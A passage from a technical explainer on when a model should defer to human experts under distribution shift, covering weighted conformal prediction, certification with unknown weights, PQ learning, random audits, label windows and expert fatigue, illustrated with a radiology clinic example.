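where w_new is the weight of the new scan. It then takes the smallest score at which the shares of all scores up to that point add up to at least 1 − α. If the weights are correct, the resulting sets contain the true label for at least a share 1 − α of target cases, on average over possible calibration sets.

The new scan's own share never counts toward the total, so the method may have to defer a scan with a large weight. Suppose the clinic has only 40 source labels, for 36 clear scans and 4 blurred ones, and the calibration weights sum to 40. A new blurred scan has a weight of 5, so the calibration shares add up to at most 40/45, or 89%, which is below a 90% target. The set must then contain every label, and the scan goes to the radiologist. For a new clear scan, the shares can reach 98.6%, so the method can set an ordinary threshold.

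Pournaderi used simulations to measure how often coverage from a single calibration set falls below the level guaranteed on average. In one design, a subgroup made up 0.1% of the source and about 2% of the target. The weights were known exactly, and the aim was 95% coverage. With 2,000, 5,000 or 20,000 calibration cases, the uncorrected weighted threshold gave coverage below 95% in 52% to 60% of the 600 calibration sets.

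This result doesn't mean that weighting failed, because an average guarantee allows individual calibration sets to fall short. Even without shift, the uncorrected threshold fell short in 52.8% of calibration sets in another of Pournaderi's simulations. The results concern set coverage, so they don't show how often a deferral rule would exceed a limit on accepted error.

To make failures rare, the clinic has to aim for higher coverage. Pournaderi derived a margin for this. In the same simulation design, the margin kept the failure rate within its 5% limit, apart from random variation. The outcome was a number instead of a class, so the prediction sets were intervals. The margin made them 22% wider with 2,000 calibration cases and 7% wider with 20,000.

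This version of the method also capped the largest weights when that helped, which reduces the influence of a few source cases but adds bias. Capping works best when the heavily weighted inputs are rare in the target. In Pournaderi's running example, a subgroup has a weight of 21 but makes up 1% of the target. Capping its weight at 1 changes coverage by at most about one percentage point, so an operator can compensate by aiming for a miss rate of 4% instead of 5%.

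In the clinic, capping the weight of blurred scans at 3 would treat them as 37.5% of the target instead of 50%. Coverage could then be wrong by up to 12.5 points, more than the 10% miss rate.

### When the weights mislead

Importance weighting can replace target labels only if each input has the same label probabilities in the source and target, every kind of target input also occurs in the source, and the weights are accurate.

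If the source had contained no blurred scans, the clinic would have had only labelled clear scans to reweight, and it would have estimated an accepted error of 2% instead of 9.7%. The effective sample size would not have shown the problem, because all the source scans would have had equal weights. The average weight over the source is a better check. It should be 1, but here it would have been 0.5, because half the target has no counterpart in the source.

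Estimated weights can also be wrong for inputs that do occur in the source. If the clinic estimated the weight of a blurred scan as 3 instead of 5, it would calculate an accepted error of 7.6%. Large weights are the hardest to estimate, because a small error in the second classifier's probability changes them a lot. Raising that probability from 0.95 to 0.98 raises the weight from 19 to 49.

Pournaderi tested two ways of estimating weights in a simulation with five input features and a true maximum weight of about 4. Errors from logistic regression, whose mathematical form matched the simulated shift, changed set coverage by at most 0.5 percentage points. A kernel method, which estimates how common inputs are from nearby examples, gave much less accurate weights. Coverage still changed by only 0.3 points, because most of the errors were unrelated to the conformal scores.

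However, the kernel weights could not give a useful guarantee. The safety margin grows with the largest weight, which was 36. The resulting margin was 20 percentage points, twice the allowed miss rate of 10%, so the method could only return a set containing every possible answer.

Even perfect weights can't correct for a change in the labelling rule. If doctors adopt a new guideline for pneumonia while the mix of scans stays the same, every weight is 1 and the estimated error doesn't change, although the model may now be wrong on scans where the two guidelines differ. The clinic can only discover this from target labels, for example by applying the binomial test to a small random sample.

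### An error limit with a minimum acceptance rate

Liu and colleagues studied the case where an operator wants to answer at least a share β of target cases, with at most a share α of those answers wrong. The operator has n labelled source cases and m unlabelled target cases. Their procedure either returns a threshold that meets both requirements at a chosen confidence level, or certifies no threshold.

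Some combinations of error limit and acceptance rate are impossible however much data the operator has. To accept the largest possible share of target inputs within an error limit α, a rule must rank them by their true probability of error and accept them, lowest first, until the average error reaches α. In the clear-and-blurred example with a 5% limit, this maximum share is 54.65%, even for a rejector that can detect blur. The clinic therefore can't promise to answer 60% of scans, though it can promise 50%, which is 4.65 percentage points below the maximum.

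The two requirements need different data. Checking the error limit takes labels, which come from the reweighted source. Checking the acceptance rate takes only unlabelled target cases, because the operator can run the rule on them and count how many it answers. Liu and colleagues proved that if the weights are known, sample sizes of the following order are enough (leaving out constants and logarithms):

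n ≈ β ÷ (κs)² and m ≈ β ÷ s²

Here s is the slack, and κ is how far the error probability of the last inputs accepted exceeds the limit. In the clinic's case, those inputs are high-confidence blurred scans. The model is wrong on 20% of them, so κ is 0.15. For a guarantee of 50% acceptance, the formulas give about 10,000 labelled source scans and 230 unlabelled target scans. The missing constants could change both numbers considerably, but guaranteeing 52.3% instead of 50% would still halve the slack and roughly quadruple both requirements.

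Liu and colleagues also proved that samples of a smaller order aren't enough when the weights are unknown. They compared two pairs of situations, each with one situation where the promise is achievable and one where it's impossible. In the first pair, the inputs are the same but the model makes slightly more errors in the impossible situation, so distinguishing the two requires labels. In the second pair, the source data are the same but the target contains slightly fewer easy inputs in the impossible situation, so distinguishing the two requires target cases. With too little data, a procedure that usually certified the achievable promise would also certify the impossible one too often. This proof covers error limits from 20% to 90%, so it doesn't establish how many cases a 5% or 10% limit requires.

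### Why unknown weights can make certification impossible

More data can't always make up for unknown weights. Suppose the operator knows only that no weight exceeds some bound of at least 2. For an error limit of 50% and a minimum acceptance rate of 50%, Liu and colleagues proved that, whatever the sample sizes, there are situations where the promise is achievable with 25 percentage points of slack but a valid procedure will refuse at least half the time.

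As a simplified example, suppose every scan is unique. Half of all possible scans are twice as common in the target as in the source, and the other half never occur in the target. The pattern that separates the two halves is too fine for anyone to detect. The target error rate depends on whether the hard scans belong to the half that occurs in the target. The labelled sample shows which source scans were hard, and the unlabelled sample shows which scans occur in the target. But no scan appears in both samples, so the clinic can't tell whether the hard scans are the ones that occur in the target.

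To make certification possible, Liu and colleagues add an assumption. The operator must divide the inputs into K groups before seeing the data, and every input in a group must have the same weight. The clinic might group scans by blur and by the model's confidence. The procedure then works as follows:

- It uses part of the source and target samples to estimate each group's weight, dividing the group's share of the target by its share of the source.
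- It tests the error limit on the remaining labelled source cases, with an extra margin for errors in the weights.
- It tests the acceptance rate on the remaining target cases.
- Among the thresholds that pass both tests, it returns the one with the highest guaranteed acceptance rate.

If weights vary within a group and are related to the model's errors there, the certificate can be false. Liu and colleagues simulated such cases and obtained false certificates, and nothing in the procedure's output showed that they were false.

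### How often the procedure certifies

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings, repeating each at least 1,000 times. They compared it with a version that used the true weights and with methods that don't guarantee both requirements.

| Method | Settings in which it certified a threshold | Settings with significantly too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
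| Estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 662 |

Neither version issued a false certificate in this test, but the version with estimated weights, which is the one an operator could use, almost never certified anything. In one setting, the known-weights version began to certify at 4,096 cases and always certified at 16,384. The estimated-weights version needed 524,288 and 1,048,576 cases for the same two results. The two versions also differ in other details, so estimating the weights may not account for the whole gap.

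Dividing the inputs into more groups makes the assumption of equal weights more plausible but requires more data. With about a million cases, the procedure certified a threshold every time with four groups, 72% of the time with eight, and never with 16.

The researchers also tried the procedure on real data, with SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia articles as the source and NewsQA's questions about news stories as the target. They required the system to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% of its answers wrong. They tested two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the procedure refused in all 1,000 runs for each model.

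They then used the labels of 4,212 NewsQA questions to estimate the highest acceptance rate possible at a 10% error limit. It was 5.0% for Llama and 20.9% for DeepSeek, far below the required 60%. Even with a 20% error limit, DeepSeek could answer only 52.5% of the questions. The refusals were therefore almost certainly correct, and more data would not have helped. The method that takes the estimates at face value certified a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, but the actual error rate was 27.8%.

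Without the NewsQA labels, though, the operator could not have known whether the procedure refused because the model was too weak or because the sample was too small, since either can make the error test fail. The procedure also refused in nearly all the simulated settings, so a refusal is weak evidence that the promise cannot be kept.

### A new threshold from confidence alone

A model's confidence often falls on harder data. *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) proposes using the size of this fall to choose a stricter conformal threshold, without estimating importance weights.

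Suppose an operator wants 90% set coverage. The method finds the confidence level below which 10% of the target inputs fall, for example 0.40, and then computes the share of source inputs below that level. If the share is 3%, the method calibrates on the labelled source cases with a miss rate of 3% instead of 10%. It also makes a similar comparison among the most confident cases and uses the lower miss rate.

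Yilmaz and Heckel tested this on image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. With a threshold set for 90% coverage on photographs, the standard conformal score gave only 38% coverage on sketches. Their method nearly restored the target coverage for this score on most of the natural shifts they tried, including sketches and unfamiliar animal breeds. They also trained a small neural network to predict the right threshold, using 90 artificially corrupted versions of the photographs, but its results on natural shifts were less consistent.

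In another test, the target was a set of infographics. Importance weighting did better than the confidence method when the calibration data included labelled images from all six styles in the collection, one of which was infographics, but slightly worse when the calibration data contained only photographs. This fits the requirement that some source cases resemble the target for importance weighting to work.

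Instead of using labels, this method relies on the assumption that a change in the model's confidence indicates how much the threshold has to move. Yilmaz and Heckel acknowledge that unlabelled data can't guarantee coverage in general, but they prove that a version of their method works in a toy model with two features. One feature always determines the label, while the other is only correlated with it, and the shift changes only the strength of that correlation.

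A shift that breaks this assumption is easy to construct. Suppose the clinic's model gave high confidence to 80% of both blurred and clear scans, but got 20% of the high-confidence blurred scans wrong. If the share of blurred scans rose from 10% to 50%, the overall distribution of confidence would stay the same, so the method would keep the old threshold. The error rate on accepted scans would rise from 3.8% to 11%. Importance weighting could detect this shift because it compares the images.

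### PQ learning

PQ learning, named after the source distribution P and the target distribution Q, defers inputs that are unlike the source data. The learner receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, and may abstain on any input. In place of target labels, it assumes that some classifier in a known family correctly labels every input in both distributions.

Suppose each rule in the family diagnoses pneumonia when a shadow is wider than some cutoff. In the source data, every patient with a shadow under 2 cm was healthy, every patient with one over 3 cm had pneumonia, and no shadow fell in between. Any cutoff from 2 to 3 cm fits these data. The rules with those cutoffs all agree on shadows outside that range, so the learner can label those scans safely. They disagree on shadows between 2 and 3 cm, so the learner defers on those.

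With a more flexible family, rules that fit the source can disagree about many more inputs, and deferring all of them might leave little for the model to answer. The learner instead uses the unlabelled target cases to look for rules that agree on nearly all source cases but disagree on many target cases, and defers the inputs where those rules disagree. Finding such rules can take a lot of computation, but Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Kalai and Kanade that learning with abstention can be efficient under any covariate shift, given a suitable learning algorithm for the family.

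With enough data, the learner gives wrong answers to at most a small share ε of all target cases and defers at most a share ε of source cases. This holds even if the source and target have no inputs in common. But the first limit applies to the generalized risk, so the accepted error can be much higher if the learner answers few target cases. The second limit covers only source cases, so the learner can defer the whole target if all its inputs are unfamiliar.

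If the shift is modest, the learner must still answer some cases. The deferral rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the source and target distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. When the share of blurred scans rises from 10% to 50%, the distance is 0.4, so the learner must still answer at least a fraction 0.6 − ε of target scans.

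The clinic in the example may not satisfy the assumption, though, because if blur hides the signs of pneumonia, no classifier can be right on every scan. The basic guarantee also applies only to a classifier that the learner chooses, so a clinic that has to keep its existing classifier can't rely on it.

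## What if the expert or the data keep changing?

The methods described so far assume that the clinic can label a random sample of its current cases. In daily use, most labels come from the radiologists' ordinary work, which covers only the scans that the rule defers, so the clinic rarely learns whether the model's answers on the other scans were right. The patients, the radiologists and the threshold can also change while the clinic is still collecting labels.

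### Labels from deferred cases only

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a language model either answers a query or passes it to a queue of experts. If the system accepts the model's answer, nobody finds out whether it was right. If it defers, the true answer arrives only once an expert reaches that query. If the model is right by luck on the first few checked answers at some confidence level, the system starts accepting answers at that level and stops receiving the labels that would correct its estimate of the model's accuracy, so the error can persist.

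A calibration set built from deferred cases is also biased. In the clear-and-blurred example after the shift, the rule accepted 7,000 of 10,000 scans, with an error rate of 9.7%. If the model is right on 90% of the low-confidence clear scans and 70% of the low-confidence blurred ones, it is wrong on 700 of the 3,000 deferred scans, or 23%. A conformal threshold calibrated on those scans would make the prediction sets too large, and the clinic would usually defer too much.

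The bias can hide errors too. Suppose a new X-ray machine leaves a mark that the model confidently mistakes for pneumonia. The rule defers none of these scans, so the error rate among deferred scans doesn't change, no matter how many wrong answers the clinic acts on. Importance weighting can't help, because the labelled set contains no scans like these.

Saketos and colleagues' algorithm avoids early overconfidence by assuming the worst. After N expert reviews at one confidence level, it finds the lowest accuracy q for which

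N · kl(observed accuracy, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T

Here T is the total number of queries the system will handle, and kl (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how different two probabilities are. The algorithm then decides as if the model's accuracy were q, allowing for the fact that each deferral lengthens the queue. With no reviews, q is zero, which favours deferral. If T is 50,000 and the model is right in all of the first 100 reviews, q is 88%. If the model keeps making no errors, q reaches 95% after 258 reviews.

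Their guarantees assume that the queries come from one unchanging distribution and that the experts are always right. Once the algorithm treats a confidence level as reliable, it may receive few further labels for queries at that level, so a later fall in accuracy there could go unnoticed.

### A random audit of accepted cases

The clinic can correct the bias by also sending a small random share of accepted scans to a radiologist. If it receives 1,000 scans a day, accepts the model's answer on 70% of them and audits 2% of those, it gets 14 labels a day. These are a random sample of the accepted scans, so the exact binomial test applies to them directly.

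Collecting 59 accepted cases takes five days. That is the smallest sample that can pass a 5% error limit, and it passes only if it contains no errors. A rule with a true error rate of 3% needs about 630 accepted cases for a good chance of passing.

| Audit rate | Extra readings per day | Days to collect 59 labels | Days to collect 630 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 5 | 45 |
| 5% | 35 | 2 | 18 |
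| 10% | 70 | 1 | 9 |

The radiologists already read 300 deferred scans a day, so even the 10% audit adds less than a quarter to their work.

Set coverage depends on all cases, so the clinic has to combine both kinds of label. Each audited scan represents 50 accepted ones and should count 50 times as much as a deferred scan. This weighting reduces the clinic's 314 daily labels to an effective sample size of about 28. A simpler method is to select 2% of all scans at random before applying the rule and calibrate only on those. This gives 20 equally weighted labels a day, and the radiologists would have read about six of those scans anyway.

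An audit also needs accurate labels. Suppose there are two possible labels, the model is wrong on 3% of accepted scans, the radiologist is wrong on 5%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 7.7% of scans. If the clinic treats her readings as the truth, it will wrongly conclude that the model's error rate exceeds a 5% limit. If fatigue raises her error rate to 10%, the disagreement rises to 12.4%, and the clinic could wrongly conclude that the model has become less accurate.

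### How long to keep old labels

The distribution may change while the clinic is collecting its 59 labels. Suppose the error on accepted scans is 2% for three days and then jumps to 10%, so that the first 42 labels come from the earlier period and the last 17 from the later one. The chance of seeing no errors, in which case the rule would pass the test, is 0.98⁴² × 0.9¹⁷, or 7%. It would have been 0.2% if all 59 labels had come from the later period. If the jump comes on the fifth day, only three of the labels are recent, and a rule with twice the permitted error has a 24% chance of passing.

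Keeping labels for less time reduces this problem but leaves fewer of them. The balance is easiest to calculate for a gradual change. Suppose the clinic estimates today's accepted error from the last W days, with m audit labels a day, while the true error p rises by d each day. The estimate lags behind the true error by about dW/2, and its expected squared error is roughly

(dW/2)² + p(1 − p) ÷ (mW)

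The first term grows with the window and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when W is the cube root of 2p(1 − p)/(md²). With 14 labels a day and an error rate near 5% that rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, the best window is about 19 days.

| Window | Labels | Standard error (points) | Lag (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 70 | 2.6 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
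| 19 days | 266 | 1.3 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| 45 days | 630 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 2.4 |

If the error rises ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about four days. In the original case, a 10% audit shortens the best window to 11 days and lowers the typical total error to about one point. But the clinic doesn't know in advance how fast things will change, and no fixed window suits both a slow drift and a sudden jump.

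Unlabelled scans can show when to discard old labels. When the clinic's share of clear scans fell from 90% to 50%, its deferral rate rose from 22% to 30%. With 1,000 scans a day, the daily rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the change would be visible within a day or two. A shift that leaves the deferral rate and the images' appearance unchanged would go undetected until the errors turned up in the audit.

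### When the expert changes

A rejector that compares the model with an expert also depends on the expert's accuracy. Suppose the clinic calibrated its rejector when the radiologist was right on 90% of scans of every kind, and suppose deferring has no other drawback. The rejector then defers scans on which the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If the radiologist's accuracy falls to 80%, the rejector still sends her the scans on which the model is 80% to 90% likely to be right, even though the model would now do better on them.

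Changes of this size do occur. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

They tested two rejectors trained to follow such changes. One has a separate "defer" output for each position in a working session. The other is a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and also receives a record of whether the expert's last checked answer was right. In use, this record is updated only when the network defers a case.

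In the first test, the systems classified CIFAR-10 photographs in sequences of 50. The simulated experts' accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

| Rejector | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate output for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
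| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The gain was largest for annotator 454, whose accuracy fell sharply after the 30th image. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers instead, the recurrent network's gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. With 200 answers per annotator, they could not distinguish the smallest gain from chance.

The second test used chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. Performance was measured as the probability that a scan with a given finding scores higher than one without it, averaged over 14 findings. This rose from 0.792 to about 0.836 for a general group of patients and from 0.774 to about 0.806 for emergency patients. Mou and colleagues based the pattern of fatigue on a study of radiology residents but exaggerated it to make the differences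 between methods clearer, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller. In the third test, on hate speech, the recurrent network raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points under three artificial patterns of drift.

The last row of the table shows that feedback contributed little. Most of the gain came from learning a timetable of when each expert does well, which requires past answers from every part of the session. Feedback helped more when an expert's accuracy departed from the timetable. When annotator 454's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points, feedback added 0.58 points.

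The recurrent network has the same problem as a clinic that labels only deferred scans. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no data on whether she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring to her occasionally to check. The random audit described above would also check this, provided the clinic gets the true labels from another source.

### Learning while experts come and go

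*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the available experts to change from case to case, along with their accuracy and the mix of inputs. For each case, the algorithm chooses either a label or an available expert, then receives feedback only on whether that choice was right.

The algorithm sometimes picks one of the other choices at random to keep learning about them. It corrects for how rarely it does this by importance weighting, so if it had a 2% chance of picking an expert, the result counts 50 times, as an audited scan did above. In the basic version, the share of random choices falls as t^(−1/3), where t is the number of cases so far, reaching 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth.

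Dang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the total loss after T cases exceeds that of the best fixed rule in their class by at most the order of T^(2/3), so the average loss per case approaches that rule's average. This result is less reassuring when conditions drift, because the best single rule for a whole year could be poor in any given month. Random checks also become rarer over time, which could delay the discovery of a late change.

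They tested a variant on 100,000 news articles in four classes, with three simulated experts. Each expert could identify two of the classes and guessed on the others, and the experts' expertise and availability changed during the test. The algorithm kept sending most articles to experts who could classify them, and its overall accuracy rose during the drift. On CIFAR10-H, the algorithm had a lower loss and higher accuracy than a rule based on confidence.

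A clinic couldn't use this method unchanged. The algorithm needs feedback on whether the model's own answers were right, which the clinic gets only from an audit. It also chooses some labels at random, and a clinic can't act on a random diagnosis. An audit avoids this second problem because it adds a reading without changing which scans the rule defers.

### When the rule changes its own expert

A new threshold changes how many scans the radiologist reads and which ones. Either change can affect her accuracy.

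Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model how an expert's accuracy changes with her workload. Their simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then tires, and each deferred case adds one unit to her workload. On one of their example curves, in a session of 200 cases, her accuracy falls to about 95% by the end if the rule defers 30% of the cases, and to about 75% if it defers 45%. A clinic that tightened its threshold, deferring more cases to reduce the model's errors, could therefore lose part of the benefit to fatigue.

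Zhang and colleagues train a rule that uses the current workload as well as the case, and they report better accuracy than existing methods at the same acceptance rate. They assume fatigue curves based on psychological research, and their simulation leaves out recovery within a session.

The effect of the mix has been harder to study because it requires real people. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first checked whether deferral produces an uneven mix. In a chest X-ray dataset, only 3.2% of the training scans belonged to the rarer class. Three common methods deferred about 10% of all scans, but 38% to 48% of the scans in that class.

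The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth galaxies. The images for all three groups came from the same two pools, and nobody received feedback.

| Share of smooth galaxies shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
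| 90% | 62% |

People did worse on whichever class made up most of their images. The overall effect of the group was not statistically significant, but the interaction between group and class was. The effect on one class alone can matter for a deferral rule. A model that classified 70% of smooth galaxies correctly would be more accurate than the people in the last row and less accurate than those in the first.

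This is the opposite of the better-known prevalence effect, in which people tend to miss rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their judgment after giving the same answer many times. In the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong. This analysis was exploratory. The participants were also members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, so trained radiologists might react differently.

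Either effect can change the experts' accuracy from what was measured under the old threshold. A clinic that moves its threshold a long way should measure its radiologists' accuracy again on the new mix of scans, which can take hundreds of readings for each kind of scan.

### Updating the threshold as labels arrive

If the clinic recalculates its conformal threshold every day as its calibration set grows, a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence for one sample size doesn't hold with 95% confidence for the whole sequence of thresholds. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a method that, with a chosen probability, limits the miss rate at every sample size at once.

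At each size n, the clinic chooses the strictest threshold whose observed miss rate is at most α − γ, where γ is a safety margin. For a miss rate α of 10% and 95% confidence,

γ = 1.44 · √(α(1 − α)h ÷ n)

h = 2 ln(1 + log₂(n/66)) + 3.49

The formula for h comes from dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure among successive doublings of the sample. The first doubling gets 3.0%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. With fewer than 66 labels, the margin is larger than α, so the method has to put every possible label in every set. The table compares the resulting average coverage with that of a threshold calibrated once, at a sample size fixed in advance.

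| Calibration labels | Calibrated once | Valid at every sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 91.2% |

The margin needed for the stronger guarantee shrinks as labels accumulate. Hultberg and colleagues proved that no margin of this kind can shrink faster and remain valid at every sample size.

The guarantee applies when the calibration cases and future cases all come from one unchanging distribution. It also applies when the calibration cases come from one distribution and the future cases from another, but only if the clinic knows the importance weights exactly. In that situation, with the weights from the clear-and-blurred example, the clinic would need about 2,000 source labels, instead of 66, before the method could return a useful threshold. Hultberg and colleagues leave inaccurate weights and data that change over time to future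 work.

The method also needs a loss that can't rise as the prediction set grows, so accepted error can't serve as the loss. A clinic with a limit on accepted error would still need to test that limit separately on audit labels.

If the drift continues, the growing calibration set becomes a problem because it keeps old labels. A clinic that detects a shift could discard its labels and start again. At 20 random labels a day, it would then have no usable threshold for four days, and each restart would have its own 5% chance of failure.
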